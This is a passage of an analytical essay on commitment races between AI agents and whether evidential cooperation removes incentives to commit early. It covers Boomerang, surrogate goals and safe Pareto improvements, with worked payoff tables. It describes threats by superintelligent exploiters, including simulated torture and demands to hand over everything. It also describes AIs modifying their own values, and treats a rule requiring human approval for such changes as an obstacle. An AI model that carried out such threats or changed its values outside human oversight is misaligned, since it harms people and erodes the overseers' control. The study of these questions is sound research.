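Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle such demands well. His warning was about consequentialists in his narrow sense, which excludes an agent that gives up $4 for the sake of a policy. But he thought AI developers might build narrow consequentialists anyway. If asked for a theory of rational choice, experts would offer CDT, EDT or standard game theory, and an AI might absorb the same ideas early in its development. Since narrow consequentialism works fairly well for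 an agent on its own, the AI might not abandon it until it was already in a commitment race.

He later became more hopeful, though he still treated the problem as one of his main priorities. He suspects that no simple rule of the kind decision theorists study would do well among many different agents that can learn about each other and modify themselves. Most humans might do better than the best such rule. He therefore suggests looking at messier designs, such as an idealised wise person with good tools, or an ordinary EDT agent with built-in resistance to exploitation. The EDT agent could use a classifier to identify exploitation and avoid any action it flags. An adversary that could simulate the agent might search for exploitation that the classifier misses, but the classifier could count signs of such a search as exploitation too.

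DiGiovanni replied that this resistance has the same weakness as probabilistic refusal, because would-be exploiters may have adopted rigid rules of their own. Kokotajlo answered that exploiters have to gain something, and an agent that never gives in to threats offers them nothing. He accepted that such an agent could still be badly hurt by agents already committed to hurting anyone who doesn't surrender. The two largely agreed after that. DiGiovanni expects such commitments to be rare, since an agent would probably need extreme values and little to lose to make one.

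Kokotajlo next suggests that an agent postpone thinking about adversaries. Early on, the agent could bind itself to keep learning about the world in general, but not to consider what hostile agents might do until it has found a good way to bargain. This would let it grow wiser without discovering demands it would then yield to. The plan depends on whether the agent can separate the two kinds of thinking and recognises the danger before it has learned too much.

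A related idea in the same exchange is for agents to commit early to a procedure. When two agents met, they would agree on a description of the world, using what they knew by then, and apply a rule such as the Nash bargaining solution. They could therefore keep improving their beliefs after committing, although they would still have to choose which rules to accept. Kokotajlo thought the idea reasonable, but he wanted stronger evidence that it was safe, because several commitments that had once looked good to him had turned out to be dangerous.

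He also thinks agents can learn from history. Some cultures let people swear binding oaths and punished those who broke them with a loss of status. Many cultures developed ideas of fairness that people with different interests could use without rewarding bullies, and agents can study how those ideas fared when cultures met. Real agents are likely to inherit some of these defences from evolution or training. The more agents have them, the less a bully can expect to gain, so an agent that understands this has less reason to bully.

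Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed similarly stuck. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Wei Dai didn't know how to turn that into a general decision theory. He found it just as plausible that agents can do no better than try to win the races as cleverly as possible, perhaps with some cooperation.

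He also disputed Kokotajlo's confidence in human examples. People give in to unfounded threats of hell, governments negotiate with terrorists, and many philosophers take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If AIs learn bargaining from people, or defer to them, they may be just as bad at it. Kokotajlo replied that human society mostly works despite these failings. Most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. Wei Dai thought exploitation could be much worse among superintelligences. A human exploiter has to keep its victims alive and reasonably content, but a superintelligent one could demand that its victims build an AI with its own values and hand everything over.

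Kokotajlo conceded that AIs which defer to humans would be about as good at avoiding the harm as humans are, and much of the probability he gives to really nasty conflict comes from that possibility. His optimism is therefore mostly about AIs that become better at it than the humans who taught them. His comparison with kidnapping also relies on a government, and agents in distant parts of the universe don't share one.

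### A delay before commitments bind

The Boomerang protocol would provide some of what a government provides. Agents would register their commitments on shared infrastructure, such as a blockchain network or a powerful international body. This infrastructure would record when each commitment arrived, and no commitment would bind until a fixed time had passed. The name comes from a version of Chicken in which a steering wheel thrown out of the window flies back, giving the driver one chance to catch it.

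Suppose that the delay is one minute. Alice registers a commitment to drive straight, and a second later Bob, who hasn't seen hers, registers the same one. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Before their commitments bind, Alice and Bob each submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw them. The seal is cryptographic, so nobody can read the decision yet and its author can't change it.
2. Bob registered later, so he may make his decision depend on Alice's. He writes that he will withdraw unless she does. Alice can't make hers depend on his, and she writes that she will keep her commitment.
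3. After the minute is up, they open the decisions. Alice's commitment stands, so Bob's lapses and he swerves.

The secrecy prevents a new race to announce a final decision. If Alice could prove before the deadline that she would never withdraw, that would be the same as throwing away an ordinary steering wheel. Under the protocol, anyone who learns her decision early can cancel her commitment, so she would be unwise to show it to Bob.

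Allowing agents to withdraw would not be enough. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, considers two AIs that each demand 60% but promise to drop the demand if it is incompatible with the other's. Each may then make its demand unconditional, for fear that the other will exploit the promise by demanding more. Boomerang reduces this worry by letting only the later agent respond and making the order known to both. Bob could still insist on driving straight in the hope that Alice swerves, but he has a safe alternative and knows that she expects him to use it.

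In the demand game, the agent that registered later would back down and get 2, while the other would get 8. If each agent is equally likely to be first, each has an expected payoff of 5, compared with 3.2 in the race without the protocol. Agents would still hurry to register, because the first gets the larger share, but the protocol is meant to confine that race to the very beginning.

A further rule lets the agents improve on a hasty result. Suppose Alice gains 10 by driving straight, while Bob loses 20 by swerving into a hedge. Both would do better if they stopped and Bob publicly conceded and paid her 1, leaving her with 11 and him with −1. But Alice would have to withdraw first, and Bob might then go back on the deal. The rule lets Bob make her decision depend on his later one, so she withdraws only if he goes through with it. This wouldn't help in the demand game, where an 8–2 split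 already divides the whole amount, so any gain for one agent is a loss for the other.

The protocol has gaps that its author acknowledges. An agent could announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted go-between to seal and submit it, which would make the announcement believable without revealing the sealed message. Agents might also ignore the rules to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Above all, they could commit elsewhere, so the protocol works only if the shared system takes far fewer resources to use or is much more credible than the alternatives.

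Boomerang requires actual communication. Even agents that predicted each other perfectly would need a shared record of who registered first and a body to enforce the rules. Agents linked only by correlation have neither, so they could not use Boomerang.

### Committing before looking

In April 2025 another writer argued that superintelligent agents could easily solve the problem because they have plenty of time to think before committing. An agent has to settle its commitments before it simulates the others and learns theirs, and before its own reasoning becomes too long for anyone else to simulate. It can put off simulating the others until it has done so.

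Suppose a civilisation simulates other ways its history might have gone and finds an AI that wants only paperclips. The AI expects that some civilisations will simulate it, and it threatens to simulate and torture the inhabitants of any that don't make paperclips. On this argument, the civilisation's mistake was to run the simulation before binding itself never to concede. The AI would have had no reason to threaten a civilisation that had already bound itself.

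Agents that all commit without looking may still clash, so the writer added a rule to limit the damage from small clashes. Each side commits to the share of a pie it wants. Two claims of 49% are compatible, but if both sides claim 51%, each has left the other 49% and destroys anything the other takes beyond that. Each then destroys a further half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. This increases the other side's shortfall and triggers more destruction, until both sides settle at 47% and 6% of the pie is wasted.

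Without the extra punishment, an agent would lose nothing by making a greedy claim. If each side only cut the other's share to 49%, an agent could claim 70%, get 49% from a firm partner and 70% from a timid one, and never do worse than if it had claimed less.

The rule works much less well for large overlaps. If both sides claim 60%, the same arithmetic leaves each with 20%, and if both claim two thirds, each gets nothing. The high claims in the demand game are 80%, so a clash between them would be as damaging as before. The writer expected superintelligences to guess each other's claims well enough to avoid large overlaps, but much of the disagreement between DiGiovanni and Yudkowsky is about whether they would.

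The writer soon became less confident. In a note dated 13 April, they gave the solution a 75% chance of working, with the doubt that an agent might unintentionally imagine another accurately enough to be influenced by it. On 16 April, they reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent that has committed never to concede could add an exception for partners that committed before they could have known about the exception. The exception helps the agent whenever it meets such a partner, and it doesn't encourage anyone to become one, because it excludes everyone who was influenced by it. But if all sensible agents add the exception, committing early and in ignorance becomes advantageous again, and the race returns. The writer still thought the punishment rule might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

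One response to the flaw is that refusal punishes the decision to become rigid, even if the agent that made it has since changed into one that can't respond. If most rigid agents used to be greedy ones, others should be suspicious of all of them. The writer came to think this might be right. But it requires early, fairly simple agents to be influenced by the way much more complex agents would treat them, which at first seemed impossible to the writer.

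Refusing to look also doesn't stop others from looking. When someone proposed a blindfold as a defence in Chicken, Kokotajlo pointed out that the other driver can still see the blindfolded one. Putting on the blindfold amounts to committing to act on one's existing beliefs, and a driver may rush to make that commitment too.

Agents linked only by correlation could follow the advice to commit without looking, since they can't look anyway. But they could not use the punishment rule, which requires each side to find out what the other claimed and to destroy some of what the other received.

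### Making conflict less destructive

DiGiovanni concluded from the exchange that humans should mostly leave the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AIs, while making sure that failed bargains do less damage. He prefers to limit the damage through a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't need to agree on what is fair, and each can demand exactly what it would have demanded anyway. They change only how they carry out the conflict if their demands clash.

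The idea began with surrogate goals. According to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the first post about them in 2017. Suppose an agent fears threats against its people. It builds a successor that cares about the people, but cares slightly more that nobody burns a certain stack of worthless paper. A threatener can now threaten to burn the paper instead. The successor gives in exactly as often as it would to an equally credible threat against the people, so the threatener loses no bargaining power. If the successor refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, only paper burns. Burning the paper also takes fewer resources than a real attack, which gives the threatener a reason to target the paper.

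*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents built on large language models. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center published its wider research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026, after a workshop in February.

In another kind of safe Pareto improvement, agents renegotiate after their demands clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over which values to give a successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Each AI could add a renegotiation clause to its strategy that applies only if the other has one too. They would make the same demands as before, but if the demands clashed, each would propose fighting for control without the doomsday device. If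 their proposals matched, they would fight that way instead. They could also agree to honour the result of a simulated war, for which the Center mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

However, agents may demand more once they know a clash will be milder. The demand game shows how badly this can turn out. Suppose the agents agree that when both commit to 8, each will get some fallback payoff instead of nothing.

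| Fallback for each after a clash | Each agent expects if 60% still commit | Share that commits once agents adjust | Each agent then expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 60% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.56 | 75% | 2.75 |
| 2 | 3.92 | 100% | 2 |

If the agents commit as often as before, the fallback helps everyone. But milder clashes make committing more attractive, and once the agents adjust, they end up worse off than without the fallback. With a fallback of 2, an agent never does worse by committing than by waiting, so everyone commits and gets 2.

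The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore looks for conditions under which agents would agree to an improvement without raising their demands. Under one candidate, which it calls participation independence, an agent demands the same whether or not its partner has agreed to the improvement. The partner then loses nothing by agreeing. This condition may be too weak, because an agent could satisfy it by demanding 60% from everyone, even if it would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that its partner would not take part. A stricter condition would rule that out, but the Center has not settled whether agents need it.

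Agents that stay out of the arrangement might also bargain harder against those that join, and agents that join might insist on different improvements and would then have to bargain over which to adopt. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, agents would each choose to take part, and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. In the demand game, that guarantee corresponds to the fallback of 2, so much depends on the assumptions that keep demands from rising. The proof assumes that agents choose their strategies independently of each other and don't expect partners who stay out to bargain harder against them for taking part.

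Surrogate goals may bring back some pressure to act early. If an agent adopts one before deciding what to demand, the successor that makes the demands cares about the surrogate and has reason to be careful. If the agent decides its demands first, it knows that any threat will target something it doesn't value, so it may make them recklessly. The Center worries that hasty commitments by early AIs, or well-meant rules imposed by developers, could prevent AIs from using surrogate goals. For example, a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval would block a surrogate goal if nobody were left to approve it. The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability.

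All of these schemes require agents to observe or predict one another. A threatener must know that the successor cares about the paper and will give in as often as before. Renegotiation requires more, because each agent must verify what the other would have demanded if it had not taken part. The Center hopes that surrogate goals will need only a check that the successor has the new goal, but distant agents linked only by correlation could not carry out even that check.

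Wei Dai noticed a remark in a 2009 discussion that correlation between agents' decisions could slow a commitment race. An agent may want to think less so that it can commit before its opponents finish thinking. But if its opponents reason as it does, its decision to think less is evidence that they will think less too, which removes the advantage. Wei Dai saw this as a possible way out of the race to think as little as possible, though he disliked the prospect of having to decide on such grounds how long an AI should think before committing. Finnveden later made a related claim that ECL discourages rash commitments.

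## The case that evidential cooperation gives agents nothing to race for

Wei Dai's remark and Finnveden's claim both concern agents that are already bargaining. Chi Nguyen went further in March 2024, writing in the comments on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* that the concept of a commitment race "doesn't seem to make much sense when thinking just about ECL". She offered this as one of several loose intuitions, said she was confused about how ECL relates to prediction-based trade, and suggested that it might be interesting to work out where the difference comes from.

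If Nguyen is right, agents that only do ECL have no reason to hurry. Finnveden's claim is about bargains in which agents do gain by hurrying, and he thinks that taking ECL seriously might make them less rash. Nguyen could be right even if Finnveden is wrong. Neither gave a model, so the calculations below for the helping game and the demand game are not theirs, and most of the reasons for Nguyen's claim have to come from elsewhere.

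### Nobody is there to give way

An agent wins a commitment race only if another agent learns of its commitment and gives in. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a board game in which a friend of Kokotajlo's announced that he was committing to make Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move. Kokotajlo didn't comply. If the friend had made the same commitment silently, it could not have influenced Kokotajlo, and the friend would still have been stuck with carrying it out.

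Every agent that does only ECL is in the position of the silent friend, because none of them finds out what the others did. Nguyen notes that an agent trading by prediction usually wants to verify that its partner is cooperating, whereas an agent doing ECL does not. She says that one could in principle do ECL with a rock, if one believed that the rock was more likely to fall given one action rather than another. That belief would be very strange, but the reasoning would still hold. There would be no point in committing first, however, because a rock can't be intimidated.

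Withholding help is also a poor threat in ECL, because the agent it hurts may have nothing to offer the one making the threat. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Nguyen and Aldred's introduction to the subject, describes three agents that decide in very similar ways, such as copies of one language model with nearly identical prompts. No two can benefit each other. Suppose that A can give money to B, B to C, and C to A. Each should give, since its giving is evidence that the others give too. If A then announces that it will give nothing until it receives twice as much, this hurts B, who can't pay A. C could pay more, but C loses nothing if A carries out the threat. B could pass the pressure on by withholding money from C, but only if the agents watch and respond to one another, which ECL doesn't require.

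Oesterheld gives an example in which help goes only one way. Luca believes that computation alone can't produce consciousness, and he cares mostly about conscious experience. Some universes may be purely computational, and Luca thinks their inhabitants feel nothing, so they can't do anything in their own world that he would value. But they may reason about cooperation as he does, and he has found ways to promote their values in our universe with little effort. Oesterheld thinks Luca should do this, because it makes it more likely that other agents, including some he can't help, will promote what he cares about. Luca has all the power, but he can't use it to get better terms because the inhabitants can't give him anything he wants.

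### A refusal puts no pressure on anyone

Even if the agents could see each other's commitments, an agent would gain nothing in the helping game by being the first to commit to refusing. The table compares this with a high claim in the demand game, and refusing and claiming high are both labeled "tough" choices.

| | Helping game | Demand game |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from being tough if the other is not | 1 | 3 |
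| Gain from being tough if the other is too | 1 | −2 |
| Best reply to a tough choice already made | Refuse | Claim fair |
| What the first tough agent then gets | 0 | 8 |

In the helping game, refusing leaves me better off whatever you do, so learning that you have refused gives me no reason to concede. I refuse too, and we both get 0. In the demand game, by contrast, a high claim gains 3 against a fair partner but loses 2 against another high claim, so announcing a high claim is worthwhile because it gives the other player a reason to concede.

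An unconditional commitment to help doesn't benefit the agent that makes it either, because the other agent can refuse. DiGiovanni describes collective action problems as posed by nature and bargaining problems as posed by other agents. The helping game fits this description of a collective action problem as long as agents can only help or refuse.

An agent might also commit to help only when a shared coin lands heads, on condition that the partner always helps. This would put pressure on the partner and be worth doing first, but only if the partner can see or foresee the commitment. The payoffs of the helping game remove any race to refuse, even among agents that watch each other, but they don't remove a race to impose conditions. ECL avoids that race only because the agents can't respond to each other's conditions, so Nguyen's claim is safer for agents linked by correlation alone than for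 similar agents that can also predict each other.

The agents may each prefer a different compromise. If they aim at different ones, their commitments will be incompatible and they may waste much of what they could have gained. But an agent can't get its favourite compromise by insisting on it first if the others never learn that it has insisted.

### Binding oneself to refuse is bad news

An agent that follows EDT must also consider its own commitment as evidence about what others will do. In the helping game, an agent whose partner is 80% likely to make the same choice expects a payoff of 0.6 from refusing and 1.4 from helping. Committing to refuse is still a choice to refuse, and the agent gains nothing by making that choice a year earlier.

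Oesterheld considers whether an agent could escape this by modifying itself to refuse while everyone else keeps helping. If its decisions were already uncorrelated with everyone else's, it could refuse without modifying itself. If they were correlated, its decision to modify itself would be evidence that similar agents were doing the same, so it should expect much more refusal than if it had cooperated.

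A cleverer plan would be to become an agent that always does the opposite of what the others do, so that its refusing to help would be evidence that they help. Oesterheld thinks this also fails. The agent would apparently have to find out what the others had decided, and it would have to help whenever they refused. Once it had committed to this rule, it couldn't choose what the rule told it to do. He compares this to someone who commits to giving the hundredth digit of π as an answer, and then answers 6 in the hope of making the digit a 6.

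A bully in a race relies on this kind of opposition, since the other agent has to give way when the bully stands firm. But correlation can produce little opposition overall in a large group. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. Oesterheld shows the limit using covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. If helping counts as 1 and refusing as 0, the average covariance between pairs in a group of *n* agents can be as high as 1/4, but it can't be lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)). For three agents the lower limit is −1/8, and for a million it is about −1/4,000,000. Some pairs may still be opposed, and Oesterheld isn't sure how strong the argument is. But an agent with no reason to think itself unusual shouldn't take its own refusal as evidence that others will help.

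Oesterheld extends the reasoning to subtler ways of getting ahead. An agent might look for a rule about whom to help that happens to favour itself, but this would be evidence that others are looking for such rules too, and some of theirs might exclude it. He makes an exception for a rule that excludes agents who don't cooperate in this way at all, because every cooperator can adopt that rule without losing anything. An agent might also talk at length about cooperation without trying very hard to benefit anyone, but this suggests that others are doing the same. Looking cooperative without helping can benefit an agent in ordinary dealings, where partners respond to what they observe, but in ECL nobody observes the agent's display.

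Agents might also compete over the values of their own civilisations. Suppose someone who cares more than most about suffering tries to make her civilisation care more about it, at the expense of nature or happiness. Her attempt is evidence that people elsewhere who care less than average about suffering are trying to do the opposite, which offsets what she achieves. Oesterheld therefore advises against shifting concern away from other cooperators' values. He allows that if a civilisation's values are very far from the cooperators' average, it may be somewhat beneficial to move them closer to it.

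These arguments depend on an agent's attempt to get ahead being much like other agents' attempts. If the agent has an opportunity that hardly anyone else has, taking it is weaker evidence about what others do. That could give the agent a reason to refuse, but not a reason to refuse early.

ECL meets some of the conditions for a race. Its agents want different things, since otherwise they would have nothing to trade, and some of them may be able to bind themselves. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that a natural way to do ECL is to commit to promoting the combined values of everyone who does it. But no agent in ECL chooses in response to another's commitment, so nobody can gain by trying to make others yield by committing before learning what they have done. Whether an agent should commit early to protect the evidence its choice provides is a separate question.

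A race also requires that an agent's commitment not be too strong a sign that its partner has committed. Near-copies don't meet this condition, but many ECL partners would. In Oesterheld's example, a billion agents are each only one percentage point more likely to help if I help, which is enough to make ECL worthwhile. But a link that weak would hardly deter anyone from racing against a single partner. Agents like these don't race because none of them responds to the others' commitments, which has little to do with how similar they are.

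### Rash commitments in other bargains

Finnveden's claim is about agents that can respond to each other. In a 2023 list of ways people might do irreversible damage through bad decisions about decision theory, he included unwise commitments by people who believe they are in a commitment race. He adds in a footnote that a premature commitment is often a gamble that may win a better bargaining position but risks leaving everyone worse off. He calls such a gamble quite uncooperative and finds it plausible that ECL could discourage it, which might be a reason to spread knowledge of ECL.

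The demand game shows how strongly two bargainers' choices would have to be correlated for claiming fair to be better than claiming high. Let *q* be the probability that the other agent claims high given that I claim high, and *r* the probability that it claims high given that I claim fair. Claiming high is worth 8 − 8*q* and claiming fair is worth 5 − 3*r*, so claiming high is better whenever *q* is below (3 + 3*r*)/8.

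For exact copies, *q* is 1 and *r* is 0. The high claim is worth nothing and the fair claim is worth 5, so the copies choose the fair claim and share equally. They don't need to agree on anything beforehand or be able to punish each other.

Agents that are less alike may still gamble on the high claim. If *r* is 0.1, the fair claim is worth 4.7, and the high claim is better as long as *q* is below about 0.41, just over four times *r*. Suppose my claiming high raises the chance that my partner does so from 10% to 30%. That is a substantial link between two separate minds, but the high claim is still worth 5.6, so I should make it.

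Less correlation is needed where partners are already aggressive. If *r* is 0.4, the fair claim is better once *q* exceeds 0.525. Correlation is therefore least effective where most partners make fair claims, which is also where a high claim is most tempting. Correlation also deters small demands better than large ones. With *r* at 0.1, a *q* of 0.19 makes a claim of 6 a mistake, but a claim of 9 remains worthwhile until *q* reaches about 0.49.

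These thresholds apply to one agent with fixed beliefs about its partner. In a population of evidential agents, the agents would adjust to one another, and even weak correlation would then do some good. Suppose that with some probability two agents reason so alike that they make the same choice, and that otherwise they choose independently. If the agents know this probability, the share that claims high settles at the point where both claims do equally well.

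| Chance that the agents' reasoning coincides | Share that claims high | Pairs that clash | Each agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 49% | 26% | 3.7 |
| 20% | 35% | 17% | 4.2 |
| 30% | 17% | 7% | 4.6 |
| 37.5% or more | 0% | 0% | 5 |

In this model, a 10% chance of coinciding cuts clashes by about a quarter, but the clashes disappear only when the chance reaches 37.5%. The figures also depend on everyone following EDT or something like it. A CDT agent would ignore the correlation even if it knew about it.

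### Whether bargainers are similar enough

The link between two agents with different aims may be far weaker than three in eight. DiGiovanni doubts that bargaining AIs would be linked so strongly, and adds that an agent may have an incentive to weaken any link that exists. If it can separate its bargaining decisions from its partner's, and is confident enough that the partner will concede, it can make a high claim without treating that claim as evidence of a clash. If an unlinked agent has a 10% chance of meeting a high claim whatever it does, its expected payoff is 7.2 from claiming high and 4.7 from claiming fair.

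Oesterheld's argument about self-modification offers a partial reply. If the two agents are similar when one considers breaking the link, its decision to break it is evidence that the other is doing the same, and two unlinked agents that both expect concessions will clash. But the agents may not have been similar at that earlier point either, or only one of them may have been able to separate its reasoning from the other's.

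An agent's self-knowledge can also weaken the evidence. DiGiovanni uses the tickle defence against the idea that people often face decisions like Newcomb's problem in everyday life. For example, an untrustworthy person's tiny facial expressions may give her away, so that antisocial acts correlate with being distrusted. But someone who already knows how trustworthy she is, and how she is thinking about her expressions, may learn nothing more from the act about how others see her. In the demand game, an agent may know before it chooses that it has a taste for risk and a low opinion of its partner's resolve. If those traits explain its high claim, it learns little about the partner from making the claim, and *q* is close to *r*. Any remaining correlation has to come from the part of its reasoning whose result it can't foresee.

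Bargainers also want different things by definition, and DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

ECL usually makes up for weak correlations with large numbers of agents, but that doesn't work here, because the only other claim that affects whether my partner and I clash is my partner's. Our bargain doesn't change if a billion distant agents are each slightly more likely to claim high because I did. Those numbers would support Finnveden's argument only if I cared about what happens in the distant agents' bargains.

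### Counting the partner's payoff

An agent with universe-wide values does care about those bargains, and this may be closer to what Finnveden meant when he called premature commitments uncooperative. Suppose two value systems are common across the universe and their supporters often bargain with each other. If a supporter of one makes a high claim here, that is evidence that distant supporters of the other make high claims against people who share her values. So she has a reason to care about her partner's payoff, even if this partner has never heard of ECL and isn't correlated with her.

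Oesterheld works through a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, in which only one player practises ECL. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the two value systems are equally common, the player who practises ECL tries to maximise the sum of both payoffs. Cooperating makes that sum 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 if the other defects, so he cooperates in either case.

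The same method favours the fair claim in the demand game. The two payoffs total ten units unless both agents claim high, in which case they total zero. An agent that counts its partner's payoff as much as its own therefore has nothing to gain by claiming high, and it expects to lose if there is any chance that its partner will also claim high.

An agent might give its partner's payoff less weight, because its choice may be weaker evidence about agents with the partner's values. The table shows how this affects two agents that give each other's payoffs the same weight but whose choices are otherwise independent.

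| Weight on the partner's payoff | Share that claims high | Pairs that clash | Each agent gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 49% | 24% | 3.8 |
| 0.25 | 36% | 13% | 4.35 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 5 |

Even a weight of 0.1 prevents a third of the clashes when there is no correlation between the two bargainers. Such a weight is therefore a more promising basis for Finnveden's claim than similarity between the partners. But it requires the partner's values to be common among agents who practise ECL, since Oesterheld's argument gives no reason to promote the values of those who don't.

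Caring about the partner also makes an agent easier to exploit. An agent that refuses to yield to a high claim gives up its own 2 units and destroys the partner's 8. If it gives the partner's units a weight of 0.5, it values that loss at 6 instead of 2. It is therefore less inclined to claim high and more inclined to give in, and a partner with no interest in ECL that foresees this has more reason to commit. Oesterheld describes a similar problem in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the player who practises ECL always cooperates, the other does best by always defecting. He concludes that the first player might punish defection to some extent, but he leaves the right strategy to further research. In the demand game, an agent might likewise sometimes refuse high claims, but it would count each refusal as a larger loss than an agent that cared only about its own share would.

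Finnveden also gives a reason for caution about spreading these ideas. He thinks careful thought could reduce the danger of unwise commitments, but he adds in another footnote that careless thought could increase it, because such mistakes come from learning and committing in the wrong order. He suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent.

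The demand game shows how partly understanding bargaining strategy could do harm. Someone who has never thought about strategy might claim 5 out of habit. She then reads about commitment races, estimates that one partner in ten will claim high, and calculates that claiming 8 has an expected value of 7.2. If she then considered her own claim as evidence about her partner's, or about the claims distant agents make against people who share her values, she might return to 5, but by then she may already have committed to 8.

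## The case that agents are still pressed to decide before they learn

Agents that do only ECL may still have a reason to decide early, even though they don't need to commit before anyone else. They can lose their reason to help by learning what the others chose, like the players in Hofstadter's game who hear from the postal worker. An agent that expects to learn this would do well to settle its choice beforehand.

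### What it costs to find out

Suppose that in the helping game the other agent helps with probability 0.8 if I help and 0.3 if I refuse. Helping raises my chance of receiving 3 by 0.5, which is worth 1.5, but I give up 1 to help. My expected value is therefore 1.4 if I help and 0.9 if I refuse, so I gain 0.5 by helping.

If I find out what the other agent did before I choose, I refuse to help, because helping leaves me worse off by 1 whatever it did. Since I can foresee this, I expect 1.4 if I bind myself to help before finding out, and only 0.9 if I leave the choice open. I would give up as much as 0.5 for a way to bind myself or to avoid finding out, though finding out does no harm once I am bound.

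Less reliable information does less damage. The table shows how much I gain by helping after I receive a possibly mistaken report of the other agent's choice.

| Chance that the report is right | Gain from helping if it reports help | Gain from helping if it reports refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 80% | −0.07 | 0.21 |
| 90% | −0.46 | −0.21 |
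| 100% | −1 | −1 |

If a report is right 70% of the time, I should still help whichever report I get. At 80%, I should refuse after a report of help, because I am then fairly sure of being helped and my choice adds little to that confidence. At 90%, I should refuse after either report. On these numbers, an agent can learn a fair amount about its partner before cooperation breaks down.

ECL also involves many partners. Learning what one agent out of a billion did hardly matters, because my choice is still evidence about all the others. Learning that exactly 31% of them help would be much worse, since my choice could then give me no further evidence about the total. An agent might come close to this kind of knowledge without observing anyone, by working out what agents who think like it usually conclude.

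*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* also raises the possibility that the distant superintelligences we might cooperate with already know everything about us, including what we do. If so, their own choices may give them no evidence about ours. Nguyen and Aldred expect that anyone working on ECL will have to deal with either updatelessness (they cite Oesterheld and Soto) or the question of when to stop learning about other civilisations.

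### What an evidential agent would turn itself into

When an agent binds itself, it chooses what kind of agent will act for it later. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden asks what successor an EDT agent would design if it could. He assumes that the agents can't predict or observe each other, so any correlation between them comes from their similar algorithms.

Finnveden has an example in which an EDT agent would reject an updateless successor, even though one seems the obvious choice. Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, in which each program can pay $1 to send the other side $10. They can choose a program that always defects or an updateless version of EDT, which evaluates its options using the beliefs its maker started with. If both deploy the updateless program, the copies will almost certainly act alike. Alice thinks there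 is a 50% chance that Bob deploys it, but she doesn't regard her own choice of program as evidence about what Bob or any program will do.

The updateless program would cooperate, because it treats its own cooperation as evidence that a matching program on Bob's side cooperates. A 50% chance of $10 is worth $5, well above the $1 cost of cooperating. For Alice, however, nothing she deploys is evidence about Bob's side, so she would be paying $1 for nothing. She therefore deploys the program that always defects.

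The updateless program is correlated with a program Bob might deploy, but Alice herself isn't correlated with anyone, and she doesn't want to make sacrifices for the sake of her successor's correlations. If she had been correlated with Bob when she chose, she would have wanted a successor that helped him, even if the successor later lost that correlation. Finnveden suspects, but hasn't proved, that an EDT agent would generally build a successor that benefits the agents it is itself correlated with when it makes the choice.

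The timing of the choice therefore matters. An agent that binds itself today can make its successor keep helping everyone the agent is correlated with today. If it first learns what half of them have done, it will want a successor that helps only the other half, and it will see no reason to add the first half back. An agent that was updateless from the start would not face this deadline.

### Evidence that is worth having

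Finnveden shows that some information about other agents helps. If all such information spoiled cooperation, agents would do best to commit at once. In one example, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, as in the helping game, but they don't know how strongly their decisions are correlated. Each can press a button that reveals this for a small fee. If the correlation is strong, paying raises the chance that the other pays by 50 percentage points, for an expected gain of $0.50. If it is weak, paying raises that chance by only 10 points, for an expected loss of $0.70.

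Suppose both think the two cases equally likely. Paying without pressing the button loses $0.10 on average, so they would not cooperate. Pressing it and paying only if the correlation is strong gains $0.25, minus the fee, so the chance to learn makes cooperation worthwhile.

By pressing the button, Alice learns how strong the correlation is but not what Bob chose. Before pressing it, she thinks that paying raises the chance that Bob pays by 30 percentage points. Afterwards the figure is either 50 or 10, which still averages 30. A perfectly reliable report of Bob's choice would reduce the figure to zero, whatever he chose. Finnveden proves that, on his assumptions, evidence leaves the expected correlation unchanged unless the evidence is the choice in question or something that choice causes. Alice could therefore safely find out whether Bob uses an algorithm like hers, as long as she doesn't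 run the algorithm to see its output.

The two agents don't need to start with the same opinion. If Alice thought a strong correlation was only 10% likely, she would still press the button for any fee below 5 cents, and Bob would press it for any fee below 25 cents.

Correlations can also run one way, which makes it less obvious what an agent should investigate. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice is evidence about Bb's, Bob's is evidence about Carol's, and Carol's is evidence about Alice's, but none of this holds in reverse. Alice should send money to Carol. She hopes Bob will help the person whose choice is evidence about his, which is Alice, so she helps Carol, whose choice is evidence about hers.

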